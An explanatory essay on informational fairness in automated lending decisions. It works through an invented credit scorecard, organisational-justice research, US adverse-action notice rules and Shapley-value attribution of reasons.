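# Informational fairness in automated decisions: what people are owed by way of explanation

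## What informational fairness means, with one refused loan as an example

Informational fairness is the quality of the information and explanation people get about a decision and how it was made. Psychologists first studied it in workplaces, where employees care about what their managers tell them as well as about pay and promotion. Researchers now apply it to automated decisions, in which software wholly or largely decides who gets a loan, a job interview or cheap insurance.

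Suppose a woman applies for a loan online. A computer program scores her application, and she gets an email saying only that she was refused. She might want to know why the lender turned her down, which facts about her it looked at, whether those facts are right, whether everyone faces the same test, and what she could do to succeed next time.

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, asked 397 people online to judge loan refusals, and told one group little more than that a company had refused someone a loan. In that group, 79% felt they lacked the information to judge whether the procedure was fair. When the researchers asked what was missing, 37% of the responses mentioned the reason for the refusal, 30% the lender's criteria and 18% the facts about the applicant that counted. Only 6% mentioned something like advice on how to get a different result. The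 participants were judging a stranger's refusal, though, and someone who needs the money may care more about advice for the next application.

The questions people ask about a system also depend on how risky they think it is. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people questioned a researcher about either an employment prediction program or a health wristband for elderly people, then decided whether to adopt it. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked.

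### The scorecard

The lender in this example is invented, and its method is much simpler than most. It gives every applicant a score:

Score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands − 3 × debt ratio in percent + 5 × years of credit history − 40 × missed payments

The debt ratio is the share of a person's income that goes to repaying debts. The pass mark is 480, and anyone who reaches it gets the loan. The applicant has an income of 30 thousand, a debt ratio of 40%, four years of credit history and one missed payment. Her score is therefore:

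500 + (2 × 30) − (3 × 40) + (5 × 4) − (40 × 1) = 500 + 60 − 120 + 20 − 40 = 420

She falls 60 points short. This type of scorecard is additive, so each factor adds or subtracts points regardless of the others. Her missed payment lowers her score by 40 points, as it would a millionaire's.

### Four kinds of fairness

She could object to the refusal on several grounds. In *Organizational Justice* (2012), the psychologist Jason Colquitt traces how researchers came to separate four kinds of fairness, which they usually call justice.

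Distributive fairness concerns the outcome. Early studies examined only this kind of fairness, and found that people compare what they get, relative to what they put in, with what others get. The applicant has a distributive complaint if she would repay as reliably as the borrowers the lender accepts.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. In the 1970s Thibaut and Walker found that people in legal disputes judge the procedure as well as the verdict, and think the procedure fairer when they can have their say. Leventhal later added other tests, including consistency, accuracy, lack of bias and some way to correct errors. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, and the lender has no way to correct the record. The procedure is then unfair to her even if she would have been refused anyway.

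Interpersonal fairness concerns how people are treated, especially whether they are shown respect. A lender who addressed her as "reject no. 4471" would be treating her unfairly in this sense, even if the decision was sound. Informational fairness concerns what she learns, and the bare email is unfair because it gives her too little information.

The last two kinds were first treated as one. In a 1986 study of recruitment, Bies and Moag grouped respect and honest explanation together as interactional justice. Greenberg separated them in 1993, since a letter can be courteous but still evasive, or frank but rude. Colquitt tested the separation in 2001 with questionnaires in two samples, and a model with four kinds of fairness fitted the answers better than models with one, two or three. The four still overlap a good deal. In later studies with the same questionnaire, ratings of procedural and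 informational fairness tended to correlate in the .60s, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Some researchers keep the older division into three. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), who ran workshops with staff of the nonprofit lender Kiva, do so in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*. They point out that most research on fairness in algorithmic decisions has looked only at how outcomes are distributed. A lender could pass every such test and still give the applicant no explanation.

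It is less obvious that a computer can be disrespectful. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how people judge automated decisions on matters such as loans, promotions and insurance. They dropped the questions about personal treatment from their questionnaire, partly because they seemed too human to apply to a computer. But in interviews, one participant called a system "rude", and others found it dehumanising to let software decide at all.

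Researchers also disagree about how much informational fairness demands. According to *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), it requires that details about the decision-making process be available. This is close to transparency, which means that information about a system is available whether or not the affected person can understand or use it. The lender could meet this standard by putting its formula on a web page that the applicant never finds. Schoeffer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the information must be thorough, reasonable and suited to the person's needs, and must help her understand the process and judge whether it is fair.

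Most studies, theirs included, measure perceived informational fairness, meaning how fair people say the information is. Participants rate their agreement with statements about the information, often adapted from Colquitt's criteria for a good explanation. A high rating shows that people feel well informed, but they may be wrong.

### Four qualities of an explanation

Asking whether an explanation is "good" runs together several things that can vary separately. Four of them matter most for the applicant.

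An explanation's completeness is how much it discloses of what determined the decision. Its specificity is how closely it concerns this person's case rather than decisions in general. Its comprehensibility is how well the people who receive it understand it. Its fidelity is how accurately it reports what the system did.

Completeness and fidelity are easy to confuse. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes them using the courtroom oath. Completeness is "the whole truth", and fidelity, which the paper calls soundness, is "nothing but the truth". In the paper's example, a program that recommends songs, an explanation loses soundness if it describes a simpler model than the program uses, and completeness if it describes only part of the program's reasoning. The paper uses "fidelity" for both qualities together, but here it means accuracy alone,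 as it now often does elsewhere.

The following notices are all invented. Each does well on one quality and badly on the other three.

| Notice to the applicant | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "S = 500 + 2a − 4b + 5c − 30d. Cut-off 480." | Completeness: it covers all four factors, the starting points and the pass mark. | Two of the weights are wrong, there is no key to the letters, and nothing concerns her own case. |
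| "Your DTI of 40 triggered rule R7." | Specificity: it gives her own debt ratio. | The lender has no rule R7, three factors are missing, and few applicants know the abbreviation. |
| "We lend only to people who own their homes." | Comprehensibility: almost anyone can follow it. | It is false, it is about applicants in general, and it leaves out every factor that counted. |
| "Scores are monotonically decreasing in DTI." | Fidelity: a higher debt ratio does always lower the score. | It covers one factor out of four, in technical language, with nothing about her. |

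An ordinary refusal letter would do better than any of these. "We refused your application because of your high debt ratio and a missed payment" is true, about the applicant, and in plain words, though it leaves out the weights and the pass mark. But it can still mislead her. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that people infer incorrect things that an explanation never stated. She might conclude that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, but she would have scored 460 and still failed. Simple wording is therefore weak evidence that applicants understand a notice, and a lender that wants to know whether they do has to ask them.

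Because the whole scorecard fits on one line, the lender could satisfy all four demands by sending her the sum above with a short explanation of each term. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of research on how to evaluate explanations, counts a scoring sheet among the models that serve as their own explanation.

### Real models and the usual ways to explain them

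Many lenders still use models that resemble the scorecard, built with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a fixed weight. But large banks and online lenders increasingly use machine learning, in which a program searches past data for patterns that predict who will repay. They have a commercial reason to switch. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), from the US nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, compared the two types of model on the same data. Machine learning improved predictive accuracy by up to 2% and, in simulations, raised approval rates by up to 4%.

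The drawback is that nobody can check such a model by hand. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with banks, describes how the factors behave differently. The effect of one can depend on another. For example, a recent missed payment on a card that the customer rarely uses may be a much weaker warning than one on a card in constant use. Risk can rise slowly with the debt ratio up to some threshold and then jump. An effect can even change direction, so that people who use an average share of their credit limit may be safer than both those who use almost none of it and those who have nearly reached it. Developers who build scorecards by hand may divide applicants into groups, usually fewer than a dozen, each with its own rules, while a machine-learning program may explore hundreds of variations. It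 may also use many similar factors, which spreads the effect of something like "late payments" across several of them.

Some lenders deal with this by restricting the model's design so that their staff can understand it. Others keep the complicated model and use a post hoc explanation method, which explains an output after the model has produced it. These explanations risk losing fidelity to the model. For example, some companies at first built a simple model to imitate the complicated one, then explained the simple model instead. FinRegLab reports wide agreement that this approach is too inaccurate for the notices lenders send to refused applicants.

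Whatever the method, the explanation an applicant receives usually takes one of three forms or combines them. Schoeffer and colleagues used all three in their study of refused loans, drawing the explanations from a working model.

The simplest explanation is a list of the factors used, with the person's own values. The study had eleven factors, including income, loan amount, credit history, education and gender. The invented applicant would see her income, debt ratio, length of credit history and missed payment, but she would not learn which of them counted against her.

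An explanation can also include how important each factor is. The study ranked the factors, with credit history first and gender last. The researchers calculated this ranking once for the whole model, so every applicant saw the same order, which makes the ranking less specific than it looks. A ranking can also be calculated for one person. By raw points, the debt ratio counted most against the invented applicant (120 points), followed by the missed payment (40). Other measures of importance can produce a different order, which matters in the United States because lenders there must state the principal reasons for a refusal.

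The third form is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the person's data would have had to differ for the result to change. With a debt ratio of 20% and everything else the same, the applicant would have scored 480 and got the loan. This is the most practical of the three forms, but it can omit a lot. She would not learn from it that the lender had a missed payment on file, which she would need to know if the record were wrong.

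Binns and colleagues tried two other forms of explanation. One described a similar past customer and what happened to them, and the other gave statistics about people of the same sex, age or occupation. Participants had doubts about both. Some objected that a person who resembles a bad borrower may still be a good one, and one participant complained that nobody could act on the statistics.

### Five views of what the lender owes her

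People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what the lender should have put in its email. On the first view, an explanation is fair if the people who receive it find it adequate. On the second, the lender owes her the specific reasons for her own result, such as her debt ratio and her missed payment. On the third, it owes her an understandable account of the procedure, so that she can see how it scores everybody. On the fourth, she should get information that helps her change or challenge the result. On the fifth, the lender should limit disclosure, since too much may overwhelm applicants or help some of them game the test.

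These views differ on three questions. The first is whether completeness, specificity and comprehensibility can be measured, and whether a single explanation can have all three. The second is whether people who feel well informed have been well informed. The third is whether good information makes a procedure fair or only lets people see how fair it already was.

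## First view: an explanation is fair if its recipients find it adequate

Organisational psychologists assess the fairness of a manager's explanation by asking the people who received it, and seldom test it against an outside standard. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) describes justice in organisations as socially constructed, meaning that an act counts as just if research shows that most people see it as just. On this view, the lender has explained its refusal fairly if refused applicants generally find the explanation adequate.

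There are good reasons to start with the recipients. Philosophers disagree about what justice requires, and Aristotle noticed that democrats and oligarchs favour different rules. A lender that picked one theory would impose it on applicants who may reject it. The applicants are also the people who need the explanation. Researchers look for the features that lead people in general to judge an explanation fair, so the view doesn't reduce fairness to one person's mood, and managers can use those features as a standard.

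### Five questions about an explanation

Under Bies and Moag's four rules of interactional justice, people in authority should tell the truth, justify their decisions, show respect and avoid improper remarks. Greenberg later split interactional justice in two, putting the first two rules under informational justice and the other two under interpersonal justice. Colquitt and colleagues report that Greenberg thought the two kinds had different effects, with courtesy making a bad outcome easier to bear and an explanation giving people the information they need to judge the procedure.

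In a popular questionnaire from 1991, the section on interactional justice still included questions about bias and having a say, which concern the procedure. Scores for procedural and interactional justice therefore rose and fell together, and some researchers merged the two. Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire stayed closer to the original definitions. Its section on informational justice has five questions, each about how far the decision-maker met one criterion.

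| Criterion | What people rate | A loan refusal that would score badly |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | How open and honest the decision-maker was | The lender hides the missed payment that it counted against her. |
| Thorough | How fully the decision-maker explained the procedure | The email announces the refusal and stops there. |
| Reasonable | How much sense the explanation made | The lender blames heavy traffic on its website. |
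| Timely | How promptly the details came | The reasons arrive three months later. |
| Tailored | How well the communication suited the person's needs | Every refused applicant gets the same letter. |

Colquitt tested whether people separate explanation from courtesy by using confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers group together as a theory predicts. If people saw the two as one thing, a single underlying factor would account for their answers to both sets of questions. A model with four kinds of justice fit the answers better, both at a university and in a workplace, which counts against this. The four kinds also predicted different outcomes. By 2012, Colquitt could cite nine later studies that supported the split between informational and interpersonal justice.

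This is good evidence that people tell the two apart, but it can't show that the five questions cover everything an explanation needs. None of them is about whether the recipient understood the explanation. The applicant could rate a page of equations as candid, thorough and prompt without understanding any of it.

### The evidence from workplaces

*How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews two decades of research on what managers say when they deliver bad news. In an early study, Bies and Shapiro had business students read several cases of questionable conduct by a manager. The half who also read an excuse for the conduct judged the manager fairer. In a follow-up, students recalled a time when their own boss had turned down a request. The more adequate they thought the boss's explanation was, the fairer they thought the boss was and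 the less anger they reported. Bies and Shapiro also found that an explanation helped only if people considered it adequate and sincere.

That last finding is central to the view because it suggests that an explanation affects people through their judgement of it. But memories are weak evidence, since people who like their boss may remember the explanation more favourably, which would produce the same pattern.

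Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, avoided this problem by measuring what employees did. A manufacturer had lost two large contracts and had to cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Greenberg chose at random which plant would get the better explanation. At that plant, the company president spoke to the staff for about 90 minutes, showed charts of the firm's cash flow, explained that the cut would prevent layoffs, and spent an hour on questions, repeatedly expressing regret. At the other plant, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts but offered no figures or apology, and agreed to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. A third plant, with no pay cut, served as a comparison.

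Each week, company staff who didn't know Greenberg's hypothesis checked how much stock had gone missing. Theft rose at both plants during the pay cut, but it rose less where the president had explained the decision thoroughly and sensitively. Employees there also felt less underpaid. Resignations differed even more, with 12 of the 53 employees resigning during the ten weeks at the plant with the short explanation, against one of 64 at the plant with the long one.

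The result is striking because everyone at both plants lost the same share of pay. Still, Greenberg tested each explanation at only one plant, and the two meetings differed in nearly every way, including the speaker's rank. The experiment therefore can't show whether employees responded to the information, the regret or the president's presence.

Greenberg's later experiments varied information and sensitivity separately. In a 1993 experiment, summarised in 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students did a paid task and then had a chance to take more money than the experimenter said they deserved. Those who heard only a curt explanation of the pay rate did so more often than those who heard a full one. In the largest experiment, reported in *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban* (Greenberg, 1994), 732 clerical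 workers heard one of several announcements of a smoking ban at their office. The announcements varied in how much information they gave about why the company needed the ban and how much concern they showed for its effect on the workers. Information and concern each made people more willing to accept the ban, and the two together had a greater effect than either alone.

In three studies in 1994, Shapiro, Buttner and Barry found that specific content and sensitive delivery both helped make people judge an explanation adequate, but that specificity explained more of their judgements. This supports a lender that concentrates on reasons rather than sympathetic phrases. Shaw and James, in *Curiosity as a moderator of explanation effects on counterproductive outcomes*, describe this kind of specificity as detailed, unambiguous information about why something bad happened. But a notice could meet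 that description by detailing the lender's general policy, without saying much about the applicant's own case.

Shapiro and colleagues also found that good content mattered more when someone delivered it aloud. They had expected this because tone and other cues, which an emailed refusal lacks, help listeners judge sincerity.

Job applicants are more like loan applicants than employees are, because applicants of both kinds may never deal with the organisation again. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 samples of job applicants, totalling 3,481 people. Explanations made applicants see the process as fairer, and the effect was larger in real hiring than in the laboratory. Laboratory experiments may therefore understate how much explanations matter to people with something at stake.

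### What the combined studies found

The broadest evidence comes from *To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of 54 independent samples. It covered judgements of fairness and three other responses: cooperation, such as working harder; retaliation, such as theft or complaints; and withdrawal, such as quitting or taking one's business elsewhere. Explanations strongly affected both fairness judgements and the other responses.

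*Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a PLANSPONSOR trade-press article on the analysis, reports that employees were about 43% less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if they got an adequate explanation. The researchers also counted feelings such as anger and stress as retaliation, so the figure doesn't show how much explanations reduced theft.

Explanations did more good after unfavourable outcomes than after favourable ones, and more good where money, relationships or moral principles were at stake. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, had similarly found across 45 samples that the fairness of a procedure affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad. Skarlicki and Folger (1997), in *Retaliation in the Workplace*, saw this pattern among 240 manufacturing employees. Unfair outcomes were associated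 with retaliation only where employees also thought poorly of the procedures and of how managers treated them. This evidence suggests that an explanation should matter a great deal when a loan is refused.

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found that excuses worked better than justifications. An excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it. The lender might write, "Our funders forbid us to lend to anyone who scores below 480." A justification accepts responsibility but defends the decision, as in "We set the pass mark at 480 to protect people from debts they can't repay."

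This is a little awkward for the view, because it seems to reward lenders for shifting the blame. A bank could say that the computer made the decision, although the bank chose the computer and set the pass mark. But excuses don't always work better. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study of companies' replies to complaints, in which customers reacted better to companies that accepted responsibility than to those that made excuses or avoided the issue. People who complain have probably already decided who is to blame. In the experiment in *Explanations*, people imagined being let down by a business. Apologies and excuses satisfied them more than justifications did, but this depended on how good they thought the explanation was.

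### Why an explanation changes the judgement

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt based their predictions on fairness theory, which the psychologists Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano developed. According to this theory, people judge a bad event by comparing what happened with what might have happened. They blame the person in charge if they think they would have been better off had that person acted differently, and that the person could and should have done so.

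The refused applicant would have been better off with the loan whatever the email said, but an explanation can change her view of whether the lender could and should have approved it. If the lender's funders forbid loans to people with scores below 480, it could not have approved a loan for her with a score of 420. If most people with that score fall into serious debt, perhaps it should not have. Either reason is enough to remove the blame, according to Shaw and James. An email that gives no reason lets her imagine that someone could easily have approved the loan and had no good reason to refuse.

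Fairness theory is about how the lender might have acted, but a counterfactual explanation describes changes to the applicant's own data. Telling her she would have passed with a debt ratio of 20% gives her no reason to think the lender was right to refuse her at 40%.

The theory also offers a reason why excuses tend to work better than justifications. A believable excuse shows that the decision-maker had no other option, so people have no reason to blame them. A justification invites people to decide whether the goal was worth the harm, as John Shaw told reporters when the meta-analysis appeared, and they may decide that it wasn't.

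Several older experiments fit this account. Folger and colleagues gave participants a bad outcome and showed them that a different procedure would have produced a better outcome. A credible explanation for the procedure reduced their anger. But Bobocel and Zdaniuk point out that other theories can explain the same findings, and that few studies have examined the mental process itself. According to one rival, fairness heuristic theory, people quickly form a general impression of whether an authority is fair and then use it to interpret everything else.

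Shaw and James found signs that both theories may be right, for different people. They promised 233 students two points of extra course credit, then announced that they would get only one. Some students heard or read a detailed explanation, and others a vague one. The experimenter then asked them to leave behind the fifteen expensive-looking pens on each desk and left the room, which gave them a chance to steal. Adequate explanations improved the behaviour and feelings of curious students but, unexpectedly, made both worse among students with little curiosity. The researchers suggest that curious people weigh what an explanation contains, as fairness theory predicts, while others rely on simple rules of thumb. If that is right, a lender could improve its notice for the average applicant and still make it worse for some.

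### When explanations backfire

A poor explanation can also be worse than none. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee, in a 2004 study that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, gave people a bad outcome with a polite message or an apology but no real reasons. These people considered their treatment less fair than did people who got no message, and they were more likely to suspect manipulation. In another experiment, observers judged a company's diversity policy more harshly after a poor excuse than after no explanation. Both results weaken the objection that this view would let a lender satisfy recipients with politeness alone, since recipients at least sometimes notice when a friendly letter gives no real reasons.

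Good explanations can also harm the people who receive them. Studies of hiring found that personalised reasons have more influence than general ones, but Ployhart and colleagues showed in 1999 that personalised reasons strengthen bad reactions as well as good ones. Rejected applicants who get an adequate explanation can lose confidence in their own abilities, because if they think the process was fair, they have to look for the cause in themselves. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2003), in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations*, confirmed that people use the fairness of a procedure to decide how far an outcome reflects on them. The loan applicant might accept that the lender treated her fairly and conclude that she is hopeless with money.

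A painful explanation from a lender may need more careful wording, but it is hardly a sign that the lender was unfair, because it can still be adequate. The greater difficulty for the view is that people disagree about adequacy, often for reasons unrelated to the explanation. When a hospital reorganised its nurses' work, nurses were more willing to believe management's account if they had a good relationship with the hospital or if their colleagues believed it.

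People's experience of injustice also affects whether they find an explanation adequate. Davidson and Friedman asked people to judge the mistreatment of an imaginary Black victim, and found that an excuse did nothing to reduce the sense of injustice among Black respondents. They attributed this to the respondents' own experiences of injustice and their identification with the victim. If an explanation is fair when most people find it adequate, it can count as fair despite such doubts. Yet people who have experienced discrimination may be better than others at recognising a hollow excuse.

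### A false explanation that people believe

The main objection to this view is that people can find a false explanation adequate. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant the next morning: "We lend only to people with at least five years of credit history, because shorter records are unreliable. You have four." She would probably find this candid, reasonable, prompt and suited to her case. But the lender has no such rule. Another year of credit history would raise her score only from 420 to 425, so she could wait a year, apply again and be refused again. Research gives the objection some support. In 1991 Shapiro found that an adequate explanation for an unethical act reduced people's anger about it.

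Defenders reply that candour is one of the five criteria, so a lie fails the test however well people receive it. Researchers in this tradition have warned managers from the beginning that an explanation can't cover up a deception. But the questionnaire records only whether the decision-maker seemed candid. It also detects lies poorly because, as Colquitt et al. (2015) point out, it measures how far people in authority kept the rules of justice and not how far they broke them. A lender that told an applicant little and one that deceived her could get the same low score, and one that deceived her skilfully would get a high score.

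Employees may well catch a manager who lies to them, because they know the manager, can watch the manager's face and can compare stories with colleagues. The loan applicant is less likely to catch a lie, because she has only an email from a company she has never dealt with before and probably no contact with anyone else it refused.

A more convincing version of the view uses people's judgements to set the standard for an adequate explanation, and the facts to determine whether a particular explanation meets it. Hardly anyone who knew the truth about the five-year rule would call the letter adequate, so on this version it is unfair even if the applicant never finds out. This is close to how Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues describe the research, which links objective features of decisions to people's perceptions of fairness. But an applicant's satisfaction no longer proves that the explanation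 was fair.

An explanation can also be candid but mistaken, and this matters more for automated decisions than for managers' decisions. A lender may explain a complicated model with a poor approximation of it, and both the lender and the applicant may sincerely believe the explanation. None of the five questions covers fidelity, which the lender would have to check by comparing the explanation with the model.

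## Second view: people are owed the specific reasons for their own result

On this view, the lender must accurately tell the applicant which facts about her led to the refusal. The letter about five years of credit history is unfair, however convincing she finds it, because the lender has no such rule. A blunt note that correctly names her debt ratio and missed payment is fair even if it makes her angry.

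American law has held lenders to a version of this view for half a century. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave people a right to know why a lender had turned them down. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, a statement of reasons meets the Act's requirements "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

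### Why the reasons should be her own

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explained the rule's purpose in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), drawing on court decisions and a 1976 Senate report. Lenders that know they must explain each refusal have a reason not to discriminate. Applicants who know why they were refused can try to improve their credit or point out wrong information the lender used.

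The best argument for individual reasons is that they help people discover wrong information about themselves. Suppose again that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. From a general account of how the lender scores people, the applicant would learn that missed payments count, but she would assume that this didn't concern her, since she has never missed one. If she sees a missed payment listed among the reasons for her own refusal, she knows that something is wrong with her file.

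Accuracy matters because people who believe a false reason may waste time trying to fix the wrong problem. Outsiders can also check whether the stated reasons are accurate. A regulator, for example, can compare the notice with the lender's scoring record without asking refused applicants how they felt about it.

The argument about discrimination is less secure. It depends on a prediction about how lenders will behave, which the CFPB supported with legal authorities rather than data. A single notice also does little to expose discrimination that has already happened. The applicant may learn that her debt ratio counted against her, but she can't tell from the notice whether the lender accepted men with the same ratio.

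On this view, lenders should also use only models whose results they can explain. The lender chose its model, so if it can't find out why using that model led it to refuse an applicant, the lender is at fault and she shouldn't have to go without the reasons. Critics can answer that this requirement could also harm applicants. Machine learning raised approval rates in FinRegLab's simulations, and a rule that kept lenders from using it could leave some people without loans they would have repaid. How serious this problem is depends on whether lenders can extract accurate reasons from complicated models.

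### Who gets a notice

Lenders owe reasons to anyone against whom they take "adverse action". Under the Act, this means refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, or refusing to lend in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. It doesn't cover refusing extra credit to a customer who is already behind on payments.

Regulation B implements the Act. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which includes the official commentary, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. An informal enquiry can also count as an application. If someone asks whether they would qualify for a mortgage, and the lender checks their record and says it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy, the lender has refused an application and owes them a notice.

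Some applicants get less. A lender that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous year may give its reasons orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. When two people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them.

Even an ordinary consumer may have to ask for the reasons. The lender can either put them in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them, and then answer her request within 30 days. The bare email in the example would therefore become legal if the lender added only its address, a standard paragraph about discrimination, the name of the agency that supervises it, and directions for requesting the reasons. An applicant who never sends the request does not learn the reasons. This is hard to defend on the second view, because the person who most needs to hear about a false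 record may not know there is anything to ask about.

### What counts as a specific reason

The reasons must be specific and principal, and they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may list only factors that the system scored, and it must include every one that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

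| What the lender might write | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards." | No. An appeal to internal standards or policies is not a specific reason. |
| "Your score was below our pass mark." | No. A low score is a result of the reasons. |
| "We refused you after checking your credit report." | No. The lender must name what it found there. |
| "These four factors lowered your credit score at the credit bureau." | No. The lender must give its own reasons for refusing. |
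| "Debt ratio. Missed payments." | Yes, if these were the principal reasons. |

Two of these failures come from confusing the Act with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law about the companies that collect and sell people's credit records. Under that law, a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report must disclose that it did so. If it used a bureau's credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. So a refused applicant may receive two lists of factors in one letter, one about the bureau's score and one about the lender's decision.

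As the last row shows, Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. In the commentary's example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The lender must name a factor even when its relevance is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car, but doesn't have to explain the relevance. The rules on reasons also don't require the lender to reveal the weights, the pass mark, or that the applicant fell 60 points short.

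When software and people both take part in a decision, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If her score had been 490 and a loan officer had then turned her down after reading her file, the notice would have to give the officer's reasons rather than factors from the scorecard. If her score had put her in a grey zone, neither accepted nor refused, and the officer had then refused her, the notice would have to include reasons from both stages.

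### One refusal with two leading reasons

All this assumes that the lender can tell which reasons were the principal ones. That isn't obvious even with the scorecard, which is as simple as a scoring system can be.

Counting raw points puts her debt ratio first and her missed payment second. But this compares her with someone who has no debts at all, and hardly any borrower is like that. The official commentary describes two other methods. Both compare her points on each factor with the average for some group of applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

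One method compares the applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. Here are invented averages for both groups, with the points the applicant gains or loses relative to each.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Her points against them | Average of all applicants | Her points against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 32 | −4 | 35 | −10 |
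| Debt ratio | 40% | 26% | −42 | 38% | −6 |
| Years of credit history | 4 | 3 | +5 | 12 | −40 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −24 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score | 420 | 485 | −65 | 476 | −56 |

Her debt ratio, for instance, is 14 percentage points higher than that of people who only just passed. Each percentage point lowers the score by three points, so she loses 42 points in this comparison. Compared with all applicants, her ratio is only two percentage points higher, so she loses 6. She also loses 40 points for her short credit history when compared with all applicants, but none when compared with people who only just passed, because their histories are even shorter.

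A lender using the first group would therefore write "debt ratio, missed payments", while one using the second would write "length of credit history, income". Her score, the pass mark and the refusal are the same in both cases, and both notices list factors the scorecard used. Under the commentary, lenders may use either method, or any other that gives results substantially similar to one of them.

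The choice could matter a great deal to her. After reading the first notice, she might pay off enough debt to get the loan. From the second, she might conclude that she should wait, which would take twelve years if nothing else changed. If the missed payment isn't hers, she would learn of the error from the first notice but not from the second, which would leave the payment out because one missed payment is exactly average among all applicants.

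A good argument for the first method here is that the average applicant, who scores 476, also fails. Comparing the applicant with this average explains why she scored lower than other people, but she would still be refused a loan if she made up the whole 56 points. The people just above the pass mark did get loans, so the differences between her and them do account for the refusal. However, few applicants may score just above the mark in a given period, which would make their averages unstable.

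Lenders don't have to tell applicants which comparison group they used. The sample letter for scoring systems in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives the reasons "you did not score well compared with other applicants" but doesn't identify those applicants. A defender of the second view could ask for one more clause naming the group, as in "Compared with people who only just qualified, you owe more relative to your income". The explanation would still be short, and it would tell the applicant what the reason means.

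### Reasons from complicated models

With a scorecard, the lender can read off how many points each factor added or subtracted. A machine-learning model may have no such points. In that case, lenders can use an attribution method, a post hoc explanation method that divides the gap between a person's result and a baseline result among the factors. A well-known family of these methods uses Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members.

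The calculation starts with a baseline, such as an average applicant. The software replaces the baseline's values with the real applicant's, one factor at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. It then repeats this for every possible order of the factors. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect across all the orders.

The lender's scorecard is additive, so the order makes no difference and the Shapley value of a factor is simply:

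Weight × (the applicant's value − the baseline value)

This is the same sum that produced the table above, so the Shapley values are her points measured against whichever group serves as the baseline. They divide up the gap between her and that group, but someone still has to choose the group.

The order matters once factors interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 30 points from anyone with both a debt ratio above 35% and at least one missed payment. The applicant's score falls to 390. A borrower with the same income and credit history, but a debt ratio of 26% and no missed payments, scores 502, which is 112 points higher.

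If the software changes the debt ratio first, the score drops by 42 points. Adding the missed payment then lowers it by another 70, the usual 40 plus 30 from the new rule. In the other order, the missed payment lowers the score by 40 and the debt ratio by 72. Averaging the two orders gives 57 points for the debt ratio and 55 for the missed payment, which splits the extra 30 points equally between them.

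If the other borrower instead has a debt ratio of 38%, they are already over the 35% threshold, so the missed payment triggers the penalty whether it or the debt ratio is changed first. The missed payment now accounts for 70 points and the debt ratio for 6. The model and the applicant are the same, but the leading reason has changed again. When features interact, the baseline affects which feature a joint effect is attributed to, as well as how large each separate effect looks.

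Real models add further difficulties. Twenty factors can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software has to estimate each factor's contribution from a sample of those orders or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Combining one person's data with another's can also produce a borrower who could not exist, such as one with no credit history and three missed payments, and the model's output for that borrower means little. If a model has many similar factors, the lender must also decide how to group them. Five measures of late payment might each rank too low to appear in a notice, even though together they hurt the application more than anything else.

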